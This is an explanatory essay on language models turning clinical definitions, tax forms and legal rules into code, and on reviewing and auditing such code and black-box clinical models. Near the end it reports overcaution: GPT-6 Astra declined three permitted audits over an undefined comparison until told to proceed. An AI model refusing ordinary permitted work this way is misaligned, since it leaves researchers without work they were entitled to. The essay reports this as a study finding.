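The hypertension program that GPT-4o learned from patient data in Aldeia and colleagues' study was a computable phenotype. For many conditions, experts have already published a definition in prose, which each hospital must translate into a query for its own database. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Translating Multimodal Phenotype Documentations into Executable EHR Phenotyping Algorithms*, Yan, Xin and colleagues (2026) gave this task to OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.1, both frontier models in 2025. The team, mainly at Vanderbilt University, chose five definitions from a public library: acute kidney injury, autoimmune diseases, familial hypercholesterolaemia (inherited high cholesterol), major cardiac events and type 2 diabetes.

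Each model received every definition in three forms: the full document, only the text and tables, and only the diagrams. The model first outlined the procedure and checked the outline against the document, then wrote the query and checked that too. Two experts rated the 30 queries from 0 to 4 on seven qualities, such as correct logic, correct timing and how much work a hospital would have to do before using the query.

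The ratings for text and tables were close to those for the full document. With only the diagrams, they fell dramatically, above all for logic, timing, the choice of medical codes and readiness for use. The experts sorted the errors into seven categories:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong logic | For autoimmune disease, o3 accepted a single diagnosis or laboratory result, although the definition requires repeated diagnoses over time. |
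| Missing medical codes | For inherited high cholesterol, Opus 4.1 left out codes for cholesterol drugs and for other causes of high cholesterol. |
| Misuse of the database | For cardiac events, Opus 4.1 searched for the names of conditions as text instead of using the database's code numbers. |
| Wrong threshold | For kidney injury, Opus 4.1 wrote "at least 3 times" the patient's usual creatinine level, although the definition says "more than 3 times". |
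| Invented content | For autoimmune disease, Opus 4.1 added conditions that the definition does not list and omitted many that it does. |
| Oversimplification | For diabetes, o3 merged several separate routes to a diagnosis into broad "or" conditions and dropped the required order of events. |
| Misread format | For kidney injury, Opus 4.1 failed to translate the diagram's rules for telling one episode from the next. |

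All 30 queries ran after minor fixes, so a hospital that only checked whether a query ran would have caught few of these errors. A reviewer with the definition at hand is much more likely to catch them. The reviewer can see the creatinine error by briefly comparing the two texts, and anyone who knows why the definition requires "repeated diagnoses" would notice that the requirement is missing. Missing codes are harder to spot because the reviewer has to look for something that is not in the query.

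Yan and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck was documentation rather than the models' ability. The drop on diagrams and the higher ratings for autoimmune disease, whose definition includes pseudo-code (an outline of the steps in near-programming language), support the view that documentation matters. However, average ratings hardly changed in the version with only text and tables, which also left out the pseudo-code. Several of the worst errors in the table, including the invented autoimmune conditions, occurred when the model had the full document. The study also tested only two models of similar strength, so it cannot show how much a more capable model would gain from the same documents. The team did not check the queries' results against patients' charts, which would have shown how many patients each error affects.

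### Tax forms and benefits rules

Tax forms are easier to translate than most rules, because they consist of numbered cells and come with instructions for computing each one. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) used language models to translate 26 American federal and state tax forms into Lean, a programming language that also lets people prove statements about programs. Each computed cell became a short function, and the full translation is more than 10,000 lines long.

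The team then ran the code on tax returns that accountants had prepared for a separate benchmark. A return counts as correct only if every cell the test checks is right. The table shows the results for the 2025 tax year. The last column shows the results after the model saw its mistakes on a few other returns with known answers and revised its program.

| Model | Model computes the return | Same, with web search | Code, first draft | Code, after revision |
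|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38.0% | 66.0% | 95.0% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40.0% | 64.0% | 52.5% | 95.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.0% | 48.0% | 55.0% | 92.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 6.0% | not reported | 62.5% | 95.0% |

The paper describes one set of 51 returns, but its percentages imply that the direct attempts covered 50 and the code only 40, so small differences mean little. The revised code's advantage is much too large for this discrepancy to explain. This test is fairer than the one on lung cancer because it uses frontier models on both sides of the comparison.

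First drafts were much less reliable, with errors in 5% to almost 50% of returns. Mistakes spread because cells depend on one another. Claude Opus 5.5's first draft got 89.3% of cells right but only 52.5% of returns. On the 2024 forms, GPT-5.5 got the refund line wrong, which made every return with a refund wrong. Revision can also introduce errors. GPT-6's first draft for 2024 got all 51 returns right, but after a round of general debugging its program got only 86.3% right. Han and colleagues' method, which tells the model exactly which cells are wrong, kept GPT-6 at 100%. On the 2025 forms, however, the method did worse than general debugging for both Claude models and Kimi K3.

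Even a perfect score on the test returns leaves part of the code untested. The 51 returns exercised 98.6% of the cells in the 2024 forms but only 73.1% of the branches, the paths created by conditions such as "if married". To look beyond the test returns, the team sampled 50 cells of Opus 5.5's code and compared them with a reference version. Claude Code, a programming tool, proved that 43 cells give the same answer as the reference for every possible input. The other seven differ for some inputs, six because of errors by Opus 5.5 and one because of an error in the reference, which gave widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit where the instructions specify $200,000.

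One of the six errors concerns an exemption for people aged 65 or over on the Virginia form. The code looks for the spouse's date of birth under the label "SpouseDOB", but the input file's label is "SpouseDOB:", with a colon, so it never finds the date and never counts an older spouse. It raises no error because it treats a missing date as a reason to give no exemption. A tax adviser who read this function would find the right age and the right exemption, and would probably approve it. A programmer would need to compare it with the input file to see the problem.

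Benefits rules are harder to collect. Georgia's manual for Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes, has 1,193 pages. "Rules as code" means publishing an official, machine-readable version of a law or policy alongside the prose. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* describes experiments from 2024 and early 2025 with GPT-4o, which is now several generations old. The researchers asked GPT-4o to fill in a template of rules for food assistance in Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. From memory, it got none of the income and asset limits right for any state. When software also supplied relevant passages from the policy manuals, GPT-4o got every category right except a few, such as deductions in Pennsylvania.

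One of those exceptions was how long Georgia approves a household for benefits. The documents did not contain the answer, and GPT-4o gave a wrong one instead of leaving the field empty. The researchers also had to write the template themselves, because without it the rules varied with the wording of the prompt. This means people had already done a large part of the work by deciding which rules exist. In a last experiment, GPT-4o wrote Python code for Georgia's work registration rules, and the researchers concluded that policies with complex logic still need human oversight.

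### When the text has two meanings

The tests on tax forms have an answer key that accountants prepared independently. For most laws, the only key is someone's reading of the same text, so a high score may mean only that the model and the grader read the text the same way. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, measured how much this matters. Language models wrote Python functions to decide whether a Korean company was legally a small or medium enterprise in a given year. Bae compared the functions' answers with a hand-written version of the rules and with 10,901 statements that listed companies made about their own status in annual reports.

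When Gemini 3.8 Flash received exactly the provisions it needed, its functions agreed with Bae's version in 98.9% of cases. They agreed with the companies' statements in only 89.0%, and Bae's own version did so in 89.1%. The 98.9% therefore measures how closely the functions match the reading of one person, who is not a lawyer. The disagreements with the companies' statements can't all be counted as legal errors, because companies can misjudge their status and the data lack some facts needed to apply the law. In a sample of 60 disagreements, about a third pointed to a test of independence from larger groups, which Bae's version leaves out.

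Which provisions the model receives can matter more than how well it translates them. Korea introduced new revenue ceilings in 2015, and an addendum let companies that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until the end of March 2018. The main text of the law does not include this exception. For companies that the addendum covered in 2015, functions written by Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with the statements in 93.5% of cases when the model received the addendum, and in 34.8% when it received only a fixed list of main provisions. A reviewer who compared the second set of functions with the main provisions might have found nothing wrong.

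A function can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. One function that Gemini wrote without the addendum gave the same companies a three-year grace period from a different article of the law. Its results are right for reports up to 2017 and, on Bae's reading, wrong afterwards. Testing it on the earlier reports would not reveal the mistake, but a reviewer who knew the addendum could see that the function applies the wrong article.

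One sentence in the addendum denies the grace period to the companies the addendum protects, but it could mean that they cannot have it while the protection lasts or that they can never have it. The two readings give different answers for 189 of the company statements, and 130 of those fit "never". Bae found no court or ministry decision on the point, and a practising lawyer preferred "never" but recommended presenting both readings. A program has to use one reading, and its code then looks as certain as the code for an undisputed rule. A reviewer will notice that a choice was made only by checking the law or by reading a comment in the code, if the model left one.

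Some provisions cannot be written as code. German rules on the minimum number of operations a hospital must perform depend partly on whether there are "justified substantial doubts", which Bae describes as a judgement that no threshold can reproduce.

### The step that often stays opaque

A guideline program needs values such as T, N and M, but the patient's record may contain only a doctor's letter. In Lu and colleagues' system, a language model reads the letter and fills in these values, and the code then calculates the cancer stage from them. With a seven-billion-parameter model, this method got the stage exactly right for 26.9% of the English records, compared with 8.1% when the model gave the stage directly.

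These errors affect the choice of treatment scenario, although a wrong stage does not always lead to a wrong scenario. The code matched the clinician's plan in 79.9% of cases when given the correct stage, and in 67.0% when the stage was calculated from the model's reading. The figure fell to 24.7% when the model passed on a free-text summary and its own guess at the stage instead of separate fields. The rules were identical each time, so a reviewer could not have detected the drop by reading them.

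The size of the problem depends on the model and on what it has to extract. Kumar and colleagues' readable extraction rules already handle simple numbers such as age or weight well. Cancer staging is harder because it requires deciding whether a phrase such as "possible involvement" counts as spread. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes. A reviewer can at least compare the extracted fields with the letter, as in Janiszewski and colleagues' triage system.

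Some systems leave even more to the model. In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 propose ten yes-or-no criteria for a task and then decide which ones each case met. A logistic regression weighted the criteria, and Claude revised them over 15 rounds based on the remaining errors. These criteria came from data rather than a guideline, but the model still decided whether each one held, as it does when it applies a guideline's criteria to a patient's letter.

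On a set of credit applications, the criteria included "Number Of Satisfactory Trades < 15" and "Percentage Of Legal Trades < 90". The system classified 69.0% of applicants correctly. When Haiku judged each applicant directly, it got 50.7% right, which is close to guessing. A credit officer can read the criteria and their weights and dispute any of them, but can't tell from them whether Haiku applied the criteria correctly. Butler and colleagues warn that a poorly calibrated model can corrupt otherwise transparent logic. They recommend separately measuring how accurately the model applies the criteria, but report only the accuracy of the final classifications.

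The opaque step is unnecessary for the credit data. The applications started as a table of numbers, which the team converted into text for the model to read. A line of Python could check without error whether a number in that table is below 15. But the team also classified emotions in online comments, where one criterion is "Contains rhetorical question structure without interrogative intent". Anyone can read that criterion, but two people could disagree about whether a given comment meets it, and no short piece of code could resolve the disagreement.

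## What can a reviewer do with code before it is used?

Aldeia and colleagues published the full hypertension program that GPT-4o learned from patient records, so anyone can review it. The program scores patients for apparent treatment-resistant hypertension, and a hospital could use the scores to decide whom to test for primary aldosteronism, a hormone disorder that doctors often miss. The final version is below, with plainer names for the data fields. The comments give GPT-4o's original constants, before an optimiser tuned them to the training data.

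```python
def resistant_hypertension(p):
    score = 0.0
    if p["high_readings_on_3_drugs"] >= 2:
        score += 0.31    # 0.4 before tuning
    if p["visits_on_4_or_more_drugs"] >= 2:
        score += 0.28    # 0.4
    if p["mean_diastolic"] > 80:
        score += 0.07    # 0.1
    if p["mean_systolic"] > 140:
        score += 0.12    # 0.1
    if p["high_readings_on_2_drugs"] > 5:
        score += -0.16   # 0.1
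    if p["high_readings_on_3_drugs"] > 5:
        score += 0.02    # 0.1
    score = min(1.0, score)
    if p["potassium_prescriptions"] > 0 and p["low_potassium_diagnoses"] > 0:
        score *= 0.45    # 0.5
    if p["mean_systolic"] < 130 and p["mean_diastolic"] < 75:
        score *= 0.77    # 0.5
    return score
```

### What the lines do

A blood pressure of 150/85 means the pressure is 150 when the heart contracts (systolic) and 85 when it relaxes (diastolic). In the data, a reading counts as high if the first number is at least 140 or the second is at least 90.

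Every patient's score starts at zero. The program adds 0.31 for at least two high readings while the patient had prescriptions for three blood pressure drugs, and 0.28 for at least two visits while the patient had prescriptions for four or more. Both conditions come from the definition in GPT-4o's prompt, under which either one is sufficient. The program then adds 0.07 if the average diastolic pressure is above 80 and 0.12 if the average systolic pressure is above 140. It subtracts 0.16 for more than five high readings on two drugs and adds 0.02 for more than five on three drugs, then caps the score at 1.

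The last two rules lower the score. One multiplies it by 0.45 for patients with at least one potassium prescription and at least one diagnosis of low potassium. The other multiplies it by 0.77 for patients whose average blood pressure is below 130 systolic and below 75 diastolic.

A doctor who knows the condition might first notice that the program never checks for existing heart failure or chronic kidney disease. The physician who labelled the patients in this dataset did not count those who already had either disease, as *A flexible symbolic regression method for constructing interpretable clinical prediction models* (La Cava, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes. GPT-4o could not have included the check, because the definition in its prompt left out these exclusions and its short list of fields had no entry for either disease. To fix this, someone would have to add data fields as well as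 a line of code.

### Following one patient

An example patient has three high readings on three drugs, several visits on four drugs, an average blood pressure of 150/85 and six high readings on two drugs. The patient also takes potassium supplements and has a diagnosis of low potassium. The table shows the score after each line of code that applies.

| Line | Score with final constants | Score with GPT-4o's constants |
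|---|---|---|
| At least two high readings on three drugs | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| At least two visits on four or more drugs | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Average diastolic above 80 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Average systolic above 140 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| More than five high readings on two drugs | 0.62 | 1.10 |
| Cap at 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Potassium prescription and low-potassium diagnosis | 0.28 | 0.50 |

Two steps look odd. With the final constants, the sixth high reading on two drugs lowers the running score from 0.78 to 0.62, even though it is further evidence of high blood pressure. The potassium line then cuts the remaining score by more than half.

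### The term that changed sign

GPT-4o's code added 0.1 for more than five high readings on two drugs, but the optimiser changed this to −0.16, so the rule now works in the opposite direction. Aldeia and colleagues describe the tuned constants as close to the ones GPT-4o wrote, which is fair for most of them but not for this one.

The change can rank patients in the wrong order. Suppose a patient had six high readings on two drugs, so the doctor prescribed two more, and the average pressure is now 135/78. This patient meets the definition, because someone who needs four drugs counts as resistant at any pressure, but the score is only 0.28 − 0.16 = 0.12. Someone who takes no blood pressure drugs and averages 150/85 does not meet the definition but scores higher, at 0.19. With GPT-4o's constants, the first patient would have scored 0.5 and the second 0.2.

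The negative term may have a sensible explanation. Patients who keep having high readings on two drugs may need a third, in which case their hypertension is undertreated, not resistant. The term could also reflect a chance pattern, since only 103 of the 899 patients available for training had the condition. A reviewer can't tell from the code which explanation is right, but can see which term to investigate.

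Tuning also changed what the score means. The optimiser tuned the program to raise AUPRC, which depends only on how the program ranks patients, so nothing kept the scores on a probability scale. They now run from −0.16 to 0.80, so the cap at 1 never has any effect. A doctor who read a score of 0.62 as a 62% chance of resistant hypertension would be misreading it.

### Is the potassium line a mistake?

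Aldosterone makes the kidneys excrete potassium, so low potassium in someone with high blood pressure can be a sign of primary aldosteronism. Aldeia and colleagues cite guidelines that recommend testing patients who have resistant hypertension or hypertension with low potassium. The patient in the table meets both criteria and scores 0.28. A patient with the same average pressure and normal potassium, who meets only the three-drug condition, scores 0.50.

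Aldeia and colleagues suspect that the line reflects how the team selected its training patients. According to La Cava and colleagues, the team chose 799 patients at random and added 100 whom its draft rules had selected for either resistant hypertension or low potassium. The sample therefore had extra patients with low potassium, some of whom had hypertension that was not resistant. If the wrongly flagged examples shown to GPT-4o included several of these patients, they could have led it to treat low potassium as evidence against the diagnosis.

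In the data as a whole, resistant hypertension was more common among patients with unexplained low potassium. Of the 172 patients with hypertension and unexplained low potassium, 73 had resistant hypertension (42%), compared with 103 of the other 1,027 (10%). The potassium line could still improve the ranking if, among patients who already score highly on drugs and blood pressure, those with low potassium are less often true cases. Someone with access to the records could check this by comparing patients whose scores were similar before the potassium line was applied.

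Whether the line is a flaw also depends on what the program is meant to predict. La Cava and colleagues built separate models for resistant hypertension and for hypertension with low potassium. If a hospital ran both and tested anyone flagged by either, the low-potassium model would probably catch the patient in the table, and the potassium line would do little harm. If the hospital used only the program above to choose patients for aldosteronism tests, the line would undermine that purpose by giving lower scores to people with two reasons to be tested.

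Guidance on whom to test has also changed since GPT-4o wrote the program. *Primary Aldosteronism* (2025), the Endocrine Society's current guideline, suggests testing everyone with hypertension. A hospital that follows it would no longer need a program to decide who qualifies, but it might want one to decide whom to test first, and low potassium should then probably raise a patient's priority. The 2025 guideline from American heart associations is more selective. It reaffirms testing in resistant hypertension whether or not potassium is low, according to *Testing for Primary Aldosteronism in Patients With Hypertension*, an article from the American Academy of Family Physicians. Low potassium is not a reason to withhold testing under either guideline.

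### Six operations

Besides reading a program and tracing cases through it, a reviewer can do four other things with the code. Some of them are also possible with a black-box model.

| Operation | Example from the hypertension program | With a black box |
|---|---|---|
| Read the rules | Notice the negative constant | Not possible |
| Trace a case | Follow one patient from 0 to 0.28 | The reviewer sees the input and the score, but the steps between them have no readable meaning |
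| Test a boundary | Compare five high readings with six | Possible, but the reviewer has to find the boundary first |
| State a property and look for a counterexample | "Another high reading never lowers the score" | Possible, by trying many inputs |
| Edit and rerun | Delete the potassium line | Developers can retrain the model, but there is no single rule to delete |
| Compare versions | See which rules changed | The reviewer can compare outputs, but not rules |

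A reviewer can check each threshold in the code by comparing two patients on either side of it. The potassium line depends on a diagnosis code, although GPT-4o could also have used the number of low test results. A patient with potassium prescriptions and ten low results, but no diagnosis code, would keep the score of 0.62. The score would drop to 0.28 on the day a doctor entered the code, even if the patient's health hadn't changed. The blood pressure thresholds are also slightly inconsistent, because a single systolic reading of exactly 140 counts as high but an average of exactly 140 does not.

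**Properties.** A property is a statement that should be true for every valid input. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) explains how software can check one. A generator produces many inputs, and a test compares the program's output for each with the property. Any input that fails is a counterexample. In Python, a tool called Hypothesis does this, and a test for the hypertension program could look like this:

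```python
@given(patients())
def test_another_high_reading(p):
    q = {**p, "high_readings_on_2_drugs": p["high_readings_on_2_drugs"] + 1}
    assert resistant_hypertension(q) >= resistant_hypertension(p)
```

Here `patients()` stands for a generator of made-up patients. For each one, the test creates a copy with one more high reading on two drugs and checks that the copy's score is not lower. The test fails for patients with exactly five such readings. Hypothesis then "shrinks" the counterexample by looking for a smaller input that still fails. It would probably report a patient with five high readings on two drugs and little else in the record, whose score falls below zero when a sixth high reading is added.

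A language model can also suggest properties. The agent in *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025) is instructed to study Python code, propose properties the code appears meant to have, and write Hypothesis tests for them. But a property taken from the hypertension code could repeat its mistake, for instance by stating that low potassium should lower the score, so someone who knows what the program is for has to approve the properties.

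Passing such a test does not prove that the property always holds, because the generator may never produce an input that breaks it. A reviewer can check every case in a program this short, because its thresholds divide all possible patients into at most 216 groups, and everyone in a group gets the same score. (There are three ranges for high readings on three drugs, two for visits on four drugs, two for high readings on two drugs, three for each average pressure, and two possible answers to the potassium question.) A spreadsheet could list every group with its score, and a doctor could sort it and look for patients in the wrong order.

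A black box has no such list. *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (2020) describes a partial substitute for properties like the one above, where raising an input should never lower the output. The method trains a decision tree to imitate the black box, then uses a solver, a program for logical problems, to compute counterexamples on the tree. The tester then tries these on the black box. This can find real violations, but the black box may still have some even if the tree has none, because the tree is only an approximation.

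A reviewer who distrusts the negative term can edit the code to delete it. The patient on four drugs with an average pressure of 135/78 then scores 0.28 instead of 0.12, and so ranks above the untreated patient, who scores 0.19. Deleting the potassium line instead would return the score of the patient in the table to 0.62.

The edit takes seconds, but to see how it affects other patients, the reviewer has to rerun the program on patients with known diagnoses. The original records are confidential, so an outside reader would need data from other diagnosed patients. Aldeia and colleagues do not report how much of the improvement from tuning came from the negative term. Deleting it might make the program easier to defend but slightly less accurate. It would also raise some patients' scores, so the hospital would have to recheck its cut-off.

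Aldeia and colleagues also published the first three versions of the program that GPT-4o wrote before the final one. The error rates are for the training patients.

| Version | Potassium rule | Non-cases flagged | Cases missed | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 8.0% | 9.8% | 0.54 |
| Second | Halves the score of patients with no potassium prescription | 1.1% | 84.1% | 0.56 |
| Third | Halves the score of patients with a potassium prescription and a low-potassium diagnosis | 4.2% | 40.2% | 0.60 |

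The potassium rule reversed direction between the second version and the third. GPT-4o received at most 20 examples of misclassified patients between versions, so the rule in the final program may have come from a handful of examples and probably did not come from medical knowledge. A reviewer with only the final version could not know this.

The history also shows why missed cases jumped. The second version gave patients a score of 0.5 for meeting one of the two main conditions, but halved the score for anyone without a potassium prescription or with an average diastolic pressure below 75. Many true cases therefore dropped to 0.25. AUPRC still rose because it measures only how patients are ranked.

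The first version of the program restated the definition from the prompt, returning 1 for patients who met either condition and 0 for everyone else. A doctor could check it in under a minute. It missed fewer cases than the next two versions, but about four in ten of the patients it flagged were false alarms. A hospital that wanted a plain yes or no might reasonably prefer it to the final version.

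None of these versions includes reasons for its rules, because GPT-4o was prompted to return a function with no comments or explanations. The system that Xu and colleagues built records more. For one critical-care program, they show the task description, extracts from the statistical and medical information given to the model, and the first and final rules with the model's written rationale for each. A reviewer can check whether a stated reason is medically sound and whether the edit does what it was supposed to do. The rationale is not evidence that the rule is right, because it is the model's own account.

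### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known example of a reader catching a dangerous rule dates from the mid-1990s. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe a project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived.)

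The project also trained a less accurate system that produced readable rules. According to one of these rules, patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. In AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana recalls that the team asked the doctors about the rule at the next project meeting. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They considered asthma a serious risk factor, so hospitals had been admitting these patients at once, often straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

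For example, suppose that 20 of every 100 pneumonia patients with asthma would die if they stayed at home, but they all go to intensive care, which reduces the deaths to 5. Among other pneumonia patients, 10 of every 100 die. In the records, patients with asthma then die half as often as the rest, and any model that fits the records well will learn this pattern. If a hospital uses the model to decide whom to send home, it will send home the patients with asthma, who will lose the intensive care that kept their death rate low.

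The researchers could easily delete the asthma rule from the readable system. Logistic regression had learned the same pattern, which they could correct by changing the weight on asthma from negative to zero or a positive number. The neural networks were harder to repair, but developers could have retrained them without the asthma patients, without the asthma field, or with those patients relabelled as deaths. The project still decided against using the networks because nobody knew what else they had learned. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as a possible example, since pregnant women with pneumonia may also receive more aggressive treatment.

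In 2015, the team returned to data from the project, covering 14,199 patients, and trained an early form of the explainable boosting machine, which graphs the effect of each field. Its AUC was 0.858, slightly higher than a random forest's 0.846. The model learned the asthma pattern again, and its graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Neither of these two patterns had been recognised in the original project. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care.

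Another graph, which plotted risk against heart rate, exposed a problem in the data. The curve had a strange shape, and it turned out that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The hospitals had apparently treated every rate in that range as normal and stored it as zero, so 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero.

These models are also easier to edit than the hypertension program. Each graph's values average zero over the training patients, so deleting a graph leaves the average risk score unchanged. Deleting a line from the hypertension program shifts the scores of everyone the line applied to.

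Like the potassium line, the asthma rule is a mistake only for some uses of the model. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired pneumonia model a good one for health insurers. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the care they actually receive, and for that purpose the lower risk for asthma is correct. The model needs repair only if doctors will use it to choose a treatment.

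The asthma case is weaker evidence against black boxes than people sometimes assume. Caruana and colleagues infer that the neural networks had learned the asthma rule, but do not describe testing this. Anyone who had thought of asthma could have tested it by changing the asthma field for a few hundred patients and checking how the predicted risk changed. The readable rules were useful because reviewers could find the problem without thinking of asthma in advance.

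The doctors' explanation may also be incomplete. In slides from an earlier talk, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. Later studies have also linked asthma to lower mortality. In *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients*, a study of severe sepsis, 21.6% of patients with stable asthma died within 28 days, compared with 34.4% of those without asthma. All of them were already critically ill, so admission to intensive care is unlikely to explain the difference. *Community-Acquired Pneumonia among Patients with COPD in Spain from 2016 to 2019* found lower hospital mortality among women with both asthma and chronic lung disease, and suggests they may have arrived with milder pneumonia.

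A reviewer who repairs the model by setting the asthma weight to zero assumes that asthma does not affect the risk, while one who sets a positive weight assumes that asthma raises it. The doctors' judgement supports a positive weight, but the reviewer cannot estimate its size from the records because they contain few patients with asthma who went without the extra care. Collecting data on more such patients would mean withholding treatment from people whom doctors believe to be at high risk, which Caruana and colleagues note would usually be unethical.

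## Is it true that black-box predictions cannot be audited?

People can audit black-box predictions, although the case for readable code sometimes rests on the claim that nobody can do so at all. Researchers have found serious flaws in black-box models by studying their outputs, and language models can now do much of the searching for such flaws. Testing the pneumonia project's neural networks, for example, could have shown whether they had learned the asthma rule.

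### How testing works

The simplest test compares a model's predictions with what later happened to people who were not in its training data. Suppose the clinic gives a diabetes test to 2,000 patients, whatever score the classifier gave them, and 100 men and 100 women turn out to have the disease. If the classifier flagged 150 of these 200 people, it missed a quarter of the cases. The clinic has to test patients with low scores too, because otherwise it can't learn whom the classifier missed.

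An overall error rate can hide differences between groups. If the classifier flagged 90 of 100 men with diabetes and 60 of 100 women with diabetes, it missed 10% of the men and 40% of the women. Anyone who has the scores, the test results and each patient's sex can calculate these rates. The tester has to decide which groups to compare, and the rates become unreliable when a group is small. In a group with five cases, one more miss raises the miss rate by 20 percentage points.

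A tester can also copy a record, change one field and send both versions to the model. Repeating the change on many records shows the field's average effect, and trying every age from 18 to 90 shows where the prediction jumps. The test doesn't require known outcomes, but the model's owner has to allow made-up records, and the tester needs some idea of what the right answer would be.

### A flaw that showed in the outputs

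*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The software gave each patient a risk score, and patients in the top 3% qualified automatically. The team obtained the scores and medical records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at one hospital. They grouped patients with similar scores and compared the health of the Black and white patients in each group.

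At the cut-off for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help. The algorithm did not use race as an input. The gap arose because the algorithm predicted patients' costs, and the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. If patients with the same score had been equally ill, the Black share of those who qualified automatically would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

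Testing the algorithm against its own target, cost, would have revealed little wrong, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to have about the same costs. The team found the flaw by comparing the scores with patients' health instead. Because they knew that the algorithm predicted cost, they could explain the flaw and see a possible remedy. They did not need to read the model's internal rules for any of this, and a readable program that predicted cost would have had the same flaw.

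### Stroke models with planted flaws

Obermeyer and colleagues started with a good question and a large set of patient records. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested whether GPT-6 Astra could find flaws without any patient records. They trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial of the 1990s. Some predicted death within six months, and the others predicted death or dependency at six months. Two were neural networks, two were sets of boosted decision trees, two were logistic regressions and two were explainable boosting machines. The last two kinds are readable, but GPT-6 Astra could not look inside any of the models.

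The team then made three flawed copies of each model by adding a rule that changed its output for some patients. Most of the rules moved the prediction by 1 on the log-odds scale, which turns a predicted risk of 50% into 27% or 73%.

| Planted flaw | Example | Found by GPT-6 Astra | Found by the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk too low for one group | Women with a severe type of stroke | 8 of 8 models | 8 of 8 |
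| Effect of a risk factor reversed | Older patients get a lower risk of death | 7 of 8 models | 8 of 8 |
| Sudden step | Risk of death jumps when systolic pressure passes 159 | 8 of 8 models | 8 of 8 |

GPT-6 Astra could only send invented patients to a model, receive the predictions and do calculations with them. Its task was to explain the model and list its problems. The prompt included descriptions of the three kinds of problem but no mention of planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra audited each model three separate times, and an audit typically took 16 minutes.

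The audits found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses came from the same model, whose flaw was the smallest of the planted reversals. The three runs on each model always agreed, so repeating an audit did not help, and the result amounts to 23 of 24 flaws found. Liu and Yang also wrote an ordinary script that tested the models with queries, and it found all 24. However, they knew which kinds of flaw to look for when they wrote it, and they gave it a list of established risk factors for stroke. GPT-6 Astra had to supply that medical knowledge itself.

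GPT-6 Astra also reported many things that were trivial or wrong. The team could check 1,089 of the reported problems, and 655 of those (60%) failed the check. For most kinds of problem, passing required an average effect of at least 0.25 on the log-odds scale.

| Reports that failed the check | Number |
|---|---|
| Present in the model, but smaller than 0.25 | 412 |
| Present for some patients only | 79 |
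| Not found in the model | 164 |

The last row is the most serious and makes up 15% of the reports the team could check. None of the script's 45 reports failed the check, but this is little evidence of the script's precision, because the script and the check measured problems the same way.

A long list of problems did not mean that a model was bad. GPT-6 Astra listed more problems per run for the original models (17) than for the flawed copies (10). The order was more informative, since the planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 successful runs. On the original models, 21 of 24 runs reported at least one problem, but the first one passed the check in only six. A hospital could therefore have a program check each reported problem, starting at the top, before a doctor reviews any of them.

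### Are the weights necessary?

An auditor who has a neural network's file can see its weights, the numbers that determine its calculations. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, tested whether this helps. They simulated patients with bleeding around the brain and trained a small network on records that left out many deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families took dying patients home. These women were about 4% of the patients, and the network's log-odds of death for them were 1.6 too low as a result. One of these women with a true risk of 50% would get a prediction of about 17%.

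GPT-6 Astra audited this network and a second one trained on unbiased records. In the table, a false alarm means the auditor reported a sizeable distortion in the unbiased network.

| Auditor | Access | Found the group | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra with a calculator | Weights and predictions | 3 of 3 runs | 1 of 3 runs |
| GPT-6 Astra with a calculator | Predictions only | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 3 runs |
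| GPT-6 Astra without a calculator | Weights only | 2 of 3 runs | 0 of 3 runs |
| Script, exhaustive search | Predictions only | Yes | No |
| Script, decision tree | Predictions only | No | No |

With a calculator, GPT-6 Astra did just as well without the weights. It fitted a simple formula to the network's predictions for a made-up population, then searched for groups whose predictions differed from the formula's, and identified the affected women almost exactly. The exhaustive search took less than a second but put the age limit at 70 instead of 65, even though the team knew what form the bias took when they designed the search.

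The result in the third row of the table depends on the instructions. Under the default instruction, GPT-6 Astra declined all three of the audits it was given without a calculator, on the grounds that the prompt did not define what the predictions should be compared with. It attempted them after the team added an instruction to choose a sensible interpretation and continue. Three weaker GPT-6 models, each with the weights and a calculator, were each run once per network. Two of them found the group, again with an age limit of 70, and two raised a false alarm.

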